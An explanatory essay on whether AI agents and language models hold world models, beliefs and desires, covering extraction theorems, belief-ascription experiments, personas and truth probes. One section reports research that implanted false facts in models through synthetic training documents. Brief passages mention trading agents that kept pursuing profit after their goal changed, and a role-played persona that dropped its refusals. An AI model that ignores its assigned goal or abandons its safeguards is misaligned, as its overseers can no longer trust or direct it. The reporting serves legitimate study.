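1. She gives the robot an either-or goal. It may flash its left light and then press the button ten times in all, with the doors opening at most k times. Or it may flash its right light and press ten times, with the doors opening more than k times.
2. She starts with k = 0 and notes only which light it flashes. The doors will almost certainly open more than no times, so a competent robot flashes the right light.
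3. She raises k by one and asks again. At k = 6, the doors will open more than six times with a probability of 0.65, so the robot still flashes right. At k = 7, they will open at most seven times with a probability of 0.62, and it switches to the left.
4. From the switch at 7 she estimates the probability as (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65.

She never has to let the robot press the button. Its first move shows which of the two it is better placed to achieve, and by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome she recovers the whole model. An agent that sometimes fails may switch too early or too late, but Richens and colleagues prove that the error stays within a limit:

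|estimate − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Ten presses make a goal of depth 21. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.2, the estimate is then off by at most 0.16. With a hundred presses (depth 201), it is off by at most 0.05. Even an agent that fails most of the time must contain an accurate model if the bound on its failure rate holds for very long goals.

By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing about any single probability from the policy of an agent that looks only one step ahead. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to get it what it wants next, but not how likely that action is to succeed.

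They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, then gave them goals with depths from 10 to 600. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 300. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition. However, these agents learned an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment tests the extraction but does not show that an agent built without a model will acquire one.

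For the agents with only 500 steps of experience, the error was 0.171 at depth 10 and still 0.155 at depth 300. Deeper questions barely improved the result, presumably because the agents' own models were wrong and the procedure was recovering them faithfully. Richens and colleagues show that, in general, if an agent acts consistently with a mistaken model, the same questions recover that model. This is an advantage over Rosenschein and Kaelbling's definition of information, which did not allow for a false belief about the charger.

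*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to surroundings the agent can only partly see and to agents that choose partly at random. The theorem covers a random agent only if its failure rate is below one half, because a robot that tossed a coin between the two lights and then did its best would reach at least half the best possible chance of success without revealing anything about the lift.

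This success does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inferring a goal requires a policy, a world model and assumptions about rationality. Richens and colleagues recover the world model from a policy and a goal. The trade-off between Anna's probabilities and her values can't arise here, because the engineer sets the goal and the robot either achieves it or does not. But she has to be right that the robot pursues that goal. The trading agents that kept seeking profit after their written goal had changed would have failed this requirement, and an engineer who trusted the written goal might have extracted a nonsensical world model.

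Competence at new goals is also weak evidence of competence in new surroundings. Suppose a warning lamp on the robot comes on whenever the motor slows. To reach goals in the building as it is, the robot needs to know only that the two go together. It needs to know which causes which once something changes, such as when somebody removes the bulb. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model. New surroundings also make the agent harder to predict. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that a world model guides the agent and derive limits on how well its past behaviour can predict what it will do somewhere new.

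### Whether the recovered model was in the agent

Suppose an engineer questions the network robot in this way and gets 0.68 for the lift doors. Did the robot store that number?

There is a good case that the agent stored something. The procedure is the same for every agent and contains no information about the building, so the figure cannot have come from the engineer. With Savage's method, by contrast, one might fit a probability function and a utility function even to an agent that acts purely at random and has learned nothing, as Richens and colleagues point out. They add that a network's policy depends on its activations, so the information must be somewhere in the activations.

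But the theorem applies to anything that is competent enough, however it works. It would apply to an enormous table, built like Block's, with an entry for every goal and every history. The engineer would extract 0.68 from this table too, though none of its entries is about how often the doors open. Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the agent explicitly represents how often the doors open.

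An interpretationist will say that nothing is missing, because believing that the doors open about two times in three is being disposed to make the choices from which the engineer inferred that belief. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) explicitly takes this view, building on Dennett. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby had claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but their proof allowed the "model" to be a policy of doing the same thing in every state. In Virgo and colleagues' version, the observer first chooses a "good set" of situations, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. If the agent can keep the situation within that set indefinitely from some starting point, the observer can assign each of the agent's inner states a belief about which situations are possible, and these beliefs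 will change with each sensor reading as they should.

Every successful regulator therefore has beliefs under some interpretation. But the observer chooses the good set, and another observer may choose differently and ascribe different beliefs. The beliefs may also be trivial, since a machine with a single inner state can have only one belief, which it never revises. Virgo and colleagues still regard the patterns that make an interpretation possible as real properties of the machine.

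The extracted world model depends less on the observer than this does, because the robot's record of success shows whether it meets the condition. So the theorem most helps the milder form of the ascription view. It picks out one ascription and gives a reason why it is the right one. Savage's theorem could not do this without ruling out cases like Anna's taxi by assumption. For the component view, the theorem gives a reason to search a capable network for the information, but it doesn't guarantee what form the information will take.

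### Robots that use the world as their model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model, so a robot need not store a description of its surroundings if it can look at them again. He built his robots in layers, each of which connected sensors directly to motors. In one robot, the lowest layer moved it away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places it could see, overriding the wandering when necessary. Another robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. Its arm began to reach when the wheels stopped turning, without any message from the part that steered the robot to the can, and its hand closed when something came between its fingers.

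The robot with competing routines is of this type, which is why moving the charger did not mislead it. Brooks's robots are good evidence that purposeful behaviour of a limited kind needs no central store of beliefs. They do not refute the theorem, because they fall outside its conditions. Herbert's behaviour was built into its wiring, and an engineer could not give it a new goal, such as fetching exactly three cans and then visiting the lift. It was not competent at a wide range of long sequences. It mostly reacted to what was in front of it, so it resembles the one-step agents, for which Richens and colleagues prove that no model is necessary.

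They do disagree with Brooks about how far his approach can go. He suggested that all intelligent behaviour might emerge from such layers, whereas they conclude that no agent can handle long and varied goals without learning how its world works. But the disagreement is smaller than their slogans make it seem. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes Brooks's later protest that he had rejected traditional representations and explicit goals, but not "representations which are partial models of the world". The theorem does not require a central store, sentences or a planner. If engineers extended Herbert layer by layer until it could carry out any order of any length, they could extract a model of the office from its choices, even though it might have no part dedicated to holding one.

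## Whether ascribed beliefs predict what language models do

An engineer who questions a robot about the lift doors has to know the robot's goal. Someone who uses a chatbot seldom knows its goal, but she can still ascribe beliefs and desires to it and check whether they predict what it does. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defended this approach in a 2025 paper on what ChatGPT wants. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) starts from Goldstein and Lederman's version of interpretationism, which requires the ascribed beliefs and desires to predict a system's actions well enough, assuming the system is rational.

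Goldstein thinks that such beliefs are real, not a convenient fiction. He compares them to tectonic plates, which exist if they belong to the best theory of geology and help explain what geologists observe. In the same way, beliefs exist if they belong to the best theory of behaviour.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, summarise Goldstein and Lederman's conclusion about a chatbot's desires: in any given conversation, it tends to be helpful, honest and harmless, as its developers trained it to be, and it also pursues goals that the prompt sets. This fits the trading agents that yielded to appeals to those trained values, but it doesn't fit as well with the ones that kept seeking profit after their prompt changed.

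Goldstein had been more cautious a year earlier. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) found strong evidence that language models represent the world internally. They left open whether a model's output is stable enough to be best explained as an attempt to achieve something. They found its behaviour in games suggestive but the data inconclusive. Smolin and Wilder's experiment is a more exact test, at least for belief.

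### One hidden number for each case

Alex Smolin, an economist, and Bryan Wilder, a computer scientist, gave nine language models decisions that each depended on one unknown fact. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile, with details such as age, weight and smoking, and the unknown fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the Werewolf cases, it read part of a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown was whether a particular player was one. In the survey cases, it read about two versions of a social-science survey experiment, and the unknown was whether the first would give a higher average result than the second. There were 500 cases of each kind, with 16 questions about each.

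| Kind of question | How many | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State a probability | 1 | How probable is it that the patient has the disease? |
| Choose one of five answers | 2 | Is it very unlikely, somewhat unlikely, and so on? |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should the patient be screened? |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20 per cent. |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one. |
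| Bet | 4 | Win 4 points if the patient has the disease and lose 1 point otherwise. |

The last three examples present the same decision in different words. If the patient has the disease with probability p, the bet gains 4p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 20 per cent. Someone who considers a missed case four times as bad as a needless test should also screen when p is above 20 per cent.

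Smolin and Wilder then tried to account for all 16 answers to a case with one hidden number, z, between 0 and 1. They interpret z as the language model's degree of belief that, say, this patient is ill. Two formulas connect it with the answers:

stated probability = z on average, with some random scatter

odds of answering yes = (odds of z ÷ odds of t)ᵇ

The odds of a number are the number divided by one minus itself, so the odds of 0.2 are 1/4. The threshold t is the degree of belief at which yes and no are equally likely, and b measures how sharply the answers change from no to yes around it. Each yes-or-no question has its own t and b, which stay the same for every patient, while z differs from patient to patient. (A similar formula covers the questions with five answers.)

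Suppose t is 0.2 and b is 2 for the plain screening decision. For a patient with z = 0.1, the odds of a recommendation to screen are (1/9 ÷ 1/4)² = 16/81, a probability of about 0.16. For a patient with z = 0.4, the odds are (2/3 ÷ 1/4)² = 64/9, a probability of about 0.88. If b were very large, the language model would almost always answer no when z is below 0.2 and yes when it is above.

The formulas also assume that nothing except z links the answers about a case. If a language model favoured screening older patients however low it estimated their risk to be, its decisions about them would agree with each other in a way z could not explain, and the predictions would be less accurate.

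Smolin and Wilder fitted the thresholds and the other settings separately for each language model and each kind of case. For cases they had set aside, they estimated z from the answers to the three questions about probability and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about probability.

### Why a higher belief must make yes more likely

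A single number can account for any behaviour if there is no limit on how the answers depend on it. For example, one could write yes as 1 and no as 0, and string the answers together into a number such as z = 0.1011. One could then read every answer off z, but z would have nothing to do with how likely the patient was to be ill.

Smolin and Wilder exclude such codes by requiring b to be greater than zero, so a rise in z always makes yes more likely. This property, called *monotonicity*, is what one would expect of someone who wants sick patients screened and healthy ones left alone. Khurram Yamin and colleagues had shown earlier in 2026 that, with two actions and two possible states of the world, the choices of an agent that roughly maximises expected utility must have this property.

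Smolin and Wilder derived another requirement, that the belief must contain all the information about the outcome that the agent uses in deciding. Suppose an observer knows z for a patient. If learning that the model recommended screening still helps her predict whether the patient is ill, the model must have used information that the ascribed belief left out. The researchers measured this leftover information and found little of it in the more capable models, on average less than 5 per cent relative to how common the outcome was.

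### Strong and weak models

Smolin and Wilder scored the predictions by taking pairs of cases to which a language model had given different answers and counting how often the formulas ranked the two correctly. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The formulas scored between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models in all three domains. By another measure, they accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in those models' answers. Scores were much lower for less capable models, and the order of the models largely matched their order on a general index of capability. All the models plotted as examples were more likely to say yes when z was higher, but the tendency was slight and noisy in weak models, while strong models switched almost cleanly at a threshold.

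They also tried giving each case two hidden numbers, and tried letting the answers depend on z through a more flexible curve. Neither change detectably improved the predictions. The second number should have helped if a capable model's answers had also depended on something else that varied from case to case, such as how cautious the model was.

The transfer tests are more demanding. In them, Smolin and Wilder used the threshold that the instructions implied, with a single adjustment shared by all questions, instead of fitting a separate threshold to each question. They fitted the formula to two of the three wordings (threshold, costs and bet) and predicted answers to the third. They did the same with the three domains, then changed the wording and the domain together. For the most capable models, the ranking scores stayed close to 1, and the formula accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent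 of the variation. Someone who had worked out how such a model decides about patients and werewolves could therefore predict its bets on a new survey experiment from its other answers about that experiment. Predictions for weak models became significantly worse.

With the best models, the stated probability alone gave an observer over 90 per cent of the predictive success that the other fifteen answers gave together. Success here is the ranking score minus 0.5, so an observer who scored 0.86 from the stated probability and 0.90 from the other fifteen answers would have 0.36/0.40, or 90 per cent. For weak models, the stated probability was a significantly poorer summary.

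These scores may understate the gap between strong and weak models. Smolin and Wilder kept a case only if they could read all 16 answers in the required format. They kept every case for GPT-5.6 Terra, but only 63 per cent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. A model that can't produce a readable answer to some question about a case probably hasn't understood that case very well, so leaving such cases out likely makes weak models look more coherent than they are.

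The ascription view needs these results to apply to language models, and a few years ago it was reasonable to doubt that anyone would get them. But a spreadsheet that added up risk points for age and blood pressure, turned the total into a probability and compared it with a threshold would also pass every test perfectly. Defenders of the ascription view can reply, as McCarthy did about the thermostat, that the spreadsheet does have one belief about each patient and hardly any others. But then a high score shows only that a system's answers about one question are consistent, while most of what makes belief interesting in people is that the same belief affects how they answer very different questions. Smolin and Wilder studied single decisions about a yes-or-no fact and leave longer tasks for later work. They also grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language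 models believe anything.

A more old-fashioned sceptic might say that language models, like printing presses, transmit content but never create it. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss this idea in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* They defend it against the objection that models write new sentences, since a new sentence may inherit its meaning from human writing, though they think other examples pose a separate challenge to it. Even if the comparison is right about meaning, a printing press lacks the disposition that Smolin and Wilder measured, which is to take some bets and refuse others.

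The ascription still depends partly on the probabilities the language model states. Multiplying the odds of every belief and every threshold by the same factor would leave all the yes-or-no decisions unchanged, so choices alone cannot show whether z should be 0.2 or 0.4, just as Anna's bets could not fix her probability of rain. Smolin and Wilder fix the scale by assuming that the probability a model states is, on average, its degree of belief. That assumption is reasonable for a question about a stranger's kidneys, but it would not be safe if the model had some reason to overstate its confidence, and tests of lying cannot rely on it.

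### Why other studies found contradictions

Several groups of researchers have reported that language models are not coherent at all, and Smolin and Wilder mention three kinds of findings. In 2025, Arka Pal and colleagues found that models' actions do not match the confidence they express. Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths, in 2024, and Chacha Chen and colleagues, in 2026, found that models state probabilities that break the rules of probability. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz, who studied GPT-3, and later Jessica Echterhoff and colleagues found that describing the same problem in different ways can lead a model to make contradictory choices.

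Much of the disagreement arises because the tests define coherence differently. Suppose a language model gives an event a 60 per cent chance but turns down a bet that would win 2 points if the event happens and lose 1 point if it doesn't. Anyone trying to maximise points would accept the bet at any probability above 33 per cent, so a test that compares the stated probability with the choice would count this as a contradiction. But the model may take such bets whenever its stated probability is above 70 per cent and refuse them whenever it is lower. An observer who knows this can predict its bets very well. In Smolin and Wilder's formula, the model has a threshold t of 0.7 for that question, and they would count it as having a belief that guides its choices.

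Beliefs that break the rules of probability can also be useful for prediction. A forecaster who gives rain a 70 per cent chance and no rain 40 per cent has made a mistake, since the two should add up to 100. But if she always overshoots by about ten points, her listeners can allow for it, and they would be wrong to conclude that she has no opinion about the weather. Smolin and Wilder point out that people make errors of this kind too. Dennett gave Stich much the same answer about the card test, and that answer also left the observer needing some help from psychology.

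The difference is only partly a matter of definition. Smolin and Wilder also compared the fitted thresholds with the instructed ones, and in the weaker models they found the kind of inconsistency that the other researchers had described. The fitted thresholds were often some way from the instructed ones, and they depended on the wording. For example, weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the same decision when it was worded differently. The strongest model's thresholds were closest to the instructed ones, and wording had little effect on them.

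A correct finding of incoherence in GPT-3 can still be a poor guide to a model from 2026. Smolin and Wilder suggest that the weaker models have degrees of belief but do not hold them as probabilities. On their account, a model's answers to different questions all draw on one underlying state, which the model converts to a number or a choice on a different scale for each kind of question. This is plausible, but it makes the ascription less useful, because an observer must learn a new conversion for each way of asking.

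A model's answers would be harder to explain away if they ranked the cases differently from one question to another, so that the patients it rated most likely to be ill were not the ones it recommended screening. No choice of thresholds could make those answers consistent. The low ranking scores of the weakest models suggest that their answers are partly like this, or just noisy.

### What a chatbot can be said to want

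The fitted threshold also indicates how a model weighs missed cases against needless tests. If it recommends a kidney test whenever the chance of disease is at least 10 per cent, it is acting as though a missed case were nine times as bad as a needless test. When the instructions don't say how bad each error is, that ratio has to come from the model itself, and an observer could reasonably call it a desire. This interpretation works only if the threshold stays the same when somebody rewords the question. In the weaker models it moved, so no single ratio would describe how they weigh the two errors.

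People who doubt that language models have preferences make a similar complaint. The blog post *What Do LLMs Want?* discusses a paper that proposes "preference audits" to test what an AI system wants. According to the passage quoted in the post, models don't want things the way humans do, but they behave as if they did, in stable patterns that come from training. The blogger doubts that such an audit is possible because, in their view, a model has no preferences to examine and appears to want whatever the story in its prompt requires.

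Interpretationists may still be able to ascribe desires to a model whose behavior changes with the prompt. Goldstein and Lederman already allow for goals that come from the prompt, and a person can act differently at work and at home and still have desires. The ascription depends on whether a short list of desires predicts the changes. If each new wording requires a new desire, the ascription is as empty as saying that a system's goal is to do exactly what it does, a goal that MacDermott and colleagues had to exclude from their measure. The results for the strongest models suggest that each new wording need not require a new desire, at least when the stakes stay the same.

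But Smolin and Wilder told the model what to value in most of their questions. Twelve of the thirteen decisions came with a threshold, a cost or a payoff, so a model that got these right was following an instruction, which is little evidence of which outcomes it would favour without one. The evidence that ascribed beliefs predict what capable models do is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence about ascribed desires.

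### The model, the conversation or the character

A popular language model takes part in many conversations at once. It may reply to one user that a player is probably the werewolf and to another that he probably isn't. The model has contradicted itself only if both replies come from the same believer, and each conversation might instead have its own.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers calls what we talk to a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted in the way interpretationists require, and the prefix leaves open whether that amounts to a real belief. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) objects that philosophers must eventually decide whether it does. That seems right, but the question of who holds the belief or quasi-belief arises either way.

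Chalmers considers four candidates, which Beckmann and Butlin describe.

- The model is the network's design together with its weights. It does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently from one conversation to another that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it.
- The physical instance is a piece of hardware that runs the model. Successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and a single processor may serve many users at once.
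- The virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware.
- The thread is the conversation's whole sequence of virtual instances. It continues even if the company switches the user to a different model halfway through.

Chalmers prefers the thread. Smolin and Wilder tested part of the dispute on Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They took 30 cases from each domain and had the model reason about each case five separate times, without asking it for a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning, which gave 25 answers per case. Which piece of reasoning the model had been given typically accounted for about half of the variation in the answers to a case.

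A further test used some of a model's answers to estimate z and then predict its other answers. The predictions were better, sometimes substantially, when both sets of answers followed the same reasoning. They were usually still better than chance when the two sets followed different lines of reasoning about the same case. Some of the beliefs that can be ascribed to a model therefore hold across all its conversations, while others are specific to one conversation and what the model has written in it.

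A defender of stored states may say that the second kind of belief is just the text. A model that has written that a player's excuse sounds hollow will give a higher figure afterwards because it reads its own words. This is probably a large part of the explanation, and an interpretationist can accept it, since people also make up their minds partly by writing things down. But it means we can't tell from the experiment whether anything besides the text carries the belief from one moment to the next.

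A language model produces one token at a time. Jonathan Birch argues that only the transcript and the shared weights connect these steps, which is not enough for a lasting subject. He calls the character in the conversation a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also stores intermediate results for each token and uses them at every later step. In Llama 3 70B, which is smaller than the leading models, the 101st token draws on 64,000 connections to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin argue that the stored results include states much like beliefs and intentions.

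On that basis, Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread. When a new model takes over a conversation, it cannot use the old one's stored results, so it has to read the transcript from the beginning and compute its own. If the first model had already chosen a rhyme for the line it was writing, the new one might choose another. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation probably contains two minds in succession. They acknowledge that their argument depends on the component view. For an interpretationist, it matters only whether the user can still predict the replies from the same beliefs and desires after the switch, which may often be possible.

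The believer may instead be a character that the model plays. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan warned that the better these systems imitate human language, the more readily people see them as more human-like than they are, and that words such as "knows" and "believes" add to the temptation. In 2023 he and his colleagues described a language model as role-playing and able to take on any of a great many characters. On this account, if a chatbot claims to believe something, the belief belongs to a character, while the model that produces the character is quite unlike a person. This raises the question of whether such a short-lived character counts as a believer.

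Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Users then interact with something like a fictional character, but the same one each time. Beckmann and Butlin use *persona* for a stable character of this kind, whose values and traits can be recognised across conversations.

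Some researchers distinguish a persona from a role that a model merely plays. They report that the usual assistant still refuses harmful requests when it plays Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, but that a model pushed more deeply into the character does not. An observer who ascribed Voldemort's desires to both would be wrong about the first, although the two might sound the same for several pages. The best reason for an interpretationist to care about personas is that they predict what a model will do when the conversation turns to something new.

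A persona can also change within a conversation. Users have written to Chalmers about an apparently conscious being that emerged after long exchanges with a chatbot, and he proposed calling this being Aura. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation of this type with Qwen3 32B and asked the model ten times who it was. Each time it called itself a "ghost in the machine". They then moved the stored results from its earlier replies slightly towards those of the usual assistant, without changing the text. The model now called itself a language model all ten times. The experiment is preliminary and covers only one model, but it bears on the doubt about the branching experiment because the persona's persistence here depended on something besides the text.

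When a new persona appears during a conversation, one believer may have changed its mind, or a second may have taken over. Beckmann and Butlin compare the case of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed drastically after an iron rod went through his head. His friends said he was no longer Gage, yet people generally think he was the same man. Gage had one continuing body, which a language model does not have. But he also kept his memories, and a new persona likewise has access to everything that happened earlier in the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin accept that this access counts against treating the new persona as a new mind, and they leave the matter open.

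When predicting behaviour, we can ascribe some attitudes to the model, others to the conversation and others to the persona. A model's general knowledge of kidney disease hardly varies between conversations, so it is convenient to ascribe it to the model. An opinion about a particular werewolf depends on the reasoning so far, so it belongs to the conversation. The values that decide whether the model will help with something harmful belong to the persona. Minsky, who gave the example of the astronomer, would not have been surprised by this. However, someone who questions a model in one conversation to find out what it will do in another may get accurate answers about attitudes that belong only to the first conversation or its persona.

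## Whether beliefs and goals can be found inside neural networks

A language model runs on the same weights even when it behaves differently from one conversation to the next, and researchers with access to the model can record every number it computes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that this access makes up for how little a language model's behaviour reveals. A person who would rather win a dollar if P is true than if Q is true shows that she finds P more likely, but a language model cannot collect the dollar and may not care about it. That part of their argument now looks weaker, because the most capable models in Smolin and Wilder's experiment bet consistently for points they could never spend. There is still another reason to look inside a model, since Anna and Beth made the same bets with different beliefs, and an observer who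 could examine how each reached her choices might have been able to tell them apart.

### How a probe works

A *probe* is a small classifier, separate from the network, that researchers train to read one piece of information from the network's activations. An engineer might use one to try to find out whether the network robot represents that its battery is low.

1. She runs the robot many times. Each time, she records the activations in one layer of the network (a group of units that work at the same stage) and notes whether the battery was low.
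2. She trains the probe on these records. A linear probe, which is a common kind, multiplies each activation h by a weight w, adds up the results with a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability:

   score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

   P(battery low) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

3. She tests the probe on new runs.

If the layer had just two units, with activations of 3 and 1, and the probe had learned weights of 2 and −4 and a constant of −1, the score would be 6 − 4 − 1 = 1 and the probability about 0.73. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probability rises the further the activations lie in that direction.

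A probe that succeeds on new runs shows that the layer carries the information, but not that the network uses it. Later layers may contain traces of the battery voltage, for example, without those traces affecting the wheels. The probe may also have learned to detect something that usually accompanies a low battery, such as a slower motor. And a large probe may compute the information itself. Given the raw camera image, it might learn to recognise the charger even if the robot's network never had.

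Chalmers relates this to philosophical theories of what gives an inner state its content. Some theories are based on information, so that a state represents cats if it reliably occurs when there are cats. Others are based on use, so that it represents cats if it makes the system talk about cats or look for them. Probes measure information. To test use, researchers intervene by changing the activations while the network is running and seeing how its output changes. In 2023, for example, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of the board from a network that played Othello. When they changed activations that stood for a black tile on square e4 into ones that stood for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a board with a white tile there.

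### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an inner state, together with a method of decoding it, is worth calling a belief. A state can meet each standard to varying degrees.

- *Accuracy*: the decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects where the network should know the answer. A state that marks "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" as true equally often fails.
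- *Coherence*: the decoded beliefs are consistent, and rewording a sentence does not change the verdict. A state fails if it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false.
- *Uniformity*: the same decoding method works across different subjects. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities. A direction that works only for the positive ones fails.
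- *Use*: the network relies on the state as a belief when it produces its output. The traces of voltage that never affect the robot's wheels fail.

False beliefs are beliefs too, but Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because they start with true beliefs, which would help to explain why language models perform so well. Davidson similarly held that an interpreter has to begin by assuming that a stranger is mostly right. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require uniformity partly for researchers' convenience. A network might track truth differently for each subject. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but nobody would know where to look for the next one. Someone who holds the component view could therefore drop the uniformity requirement but not the use requirement.

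Use is the hardest standard to test, because true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether statements were true and tested how shifting the activations from true towards false affected their answers. But a belief should affect more than answers to questions about truth. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine shifting a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then advises somebody going out in the rain to take a newspaper, it was probably using that representation as a belief.

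### The search for a truth direction

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find what language models believe without using labels for which sentences were true. Such a method would be especially useful for questions that nobody can answer, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. We can't label either answer as true, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to one. Burns and colleagues paired each statement with its opposite and searched for a direction in the model's activations that gave each pair probabilities adding up to one, while penalising the uninformative solution of one half for both. In effect, they relied only on coherence, whereas Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell relied only on accuracy, training their probes on sentences already labelled true or false.

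Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods in an earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Azaria and Mitchell's sentences had included "Paris is the capital of France" but none containing "not". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, close to chance, even when the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences. The method of Burns and colleagues was also fragile.

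Their explanation was that many other properties coincide with truth on any set of sentences researchers can label with confidence. A plainly true sentence is usually also easy to verify online and believed by most people in the West. These properties can be roughly as coherent as truth, so a probe that only has to be accurate or coherent may detect one of them instead of truth.

By 2025, truth probes had improved on simple statements. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on activations from a middle layer of Llama 3.3 70B, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. The probes also worked well on other sets of simple statements, including ones Marks and Tegmark had assembled. It was harder to determine what a probe's output of "true" means when a model has been told something false.

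### Implanting a false fact

Slocum and colleagues gave language models false beliefs and measured how deeply the models held them. They used 24 falsehoods, the most plausible of which were invented news items dated after the model's training data ended. Others contradicted older news or were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The most blatant included the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

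They compared three ways of implanting a falsehood. The first put it in the system prompt, using the best of 20 prompts that another model had written to be as persuasive as possible. The second edited the weights that connect a subject with a fact about it. The third trained the model on a mix of 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the falsehood for granted.

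One falsehood was that cakes bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 350. To see how widely the model applied it, Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the belief, either by telling the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles, or by having a second model argue against the belief for four turns.

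Prompts and invented documents both affected even the indirect answers, but editing mostly did not. Under pressure, the prompted models often gave up the falsehood, while those trained on documents usually kept it unless it was blatant. Slocum and colleagues also tested six falsehoods in another model, Qwen3-32B, with up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning, and found that more reasoning made little difference. Variety in the documents mattered more. Training on paraphrases of a single text was enough to make a model state the falsehood when asked directly, but varied documents were much better at making it affect answers on related subjects. So a model's ability to state a claim is a poor measure of how much the model relies on that claim.

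The standard truth probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false, whether the falsehoods came from documents or only from a prompt. But the prompted models readily abandoned the same falsehoods under pressure. The probes may therefore have been detecting something like "true in the situation the prompt describes", one of the properties that Levinstein and Herrmann had warned could be mistaken for belief.

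Slocum and colleagues also trained a stricter probe. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They then trained the probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods. After document training, it missed all the invented news dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five items of older false news. Even where the probe detected a falsehood, the model may still have believed it. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have been detecting a trace of that wording.

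On this evidence, a truth probe can sort ordinary statements into true and false quite well, but its labels do not establish which statements the model would stand by and which it disbelieves.

### Beliefs about what a traveller wants

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, tested more directly whether a model uses the beliefs that a probe can decode. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a traveller and then learns which flight the traveller preferred. Flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The traveller gives each feature a hidden weight between −1 and 1, and a flight's value is the weighted sum of its features. The relevant beliefs are about what the traveller wants. An ideal assistant would start with a probability for every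 possible set of weights and revise these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

Tsvilodub and colleagues studied two versions of the language model Gemma 2 9B, one trained to copy the ideal assistant's recommendations and the other to predict the traveller's actual choices. The first agreed with the ideal assistant 84 per cent of the time and the second 69 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

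The researchers trained one set of probes to read the model's beliefs about the traveller and another to read its choice of flight. They scored the belief probes against the ideal assistant's beliefs, on a scale where zero is a perfect match and an uninformed guess scores above 0.6. The best belief probes scored 0.25 for the first version of the model and 0.40 for the second. The choice probes agreed with the ideal assistant's recommendation 87 per cent of the time for the first version and 71 per cent for the second, compared with 37 per cent for the original model, before either kind of training.

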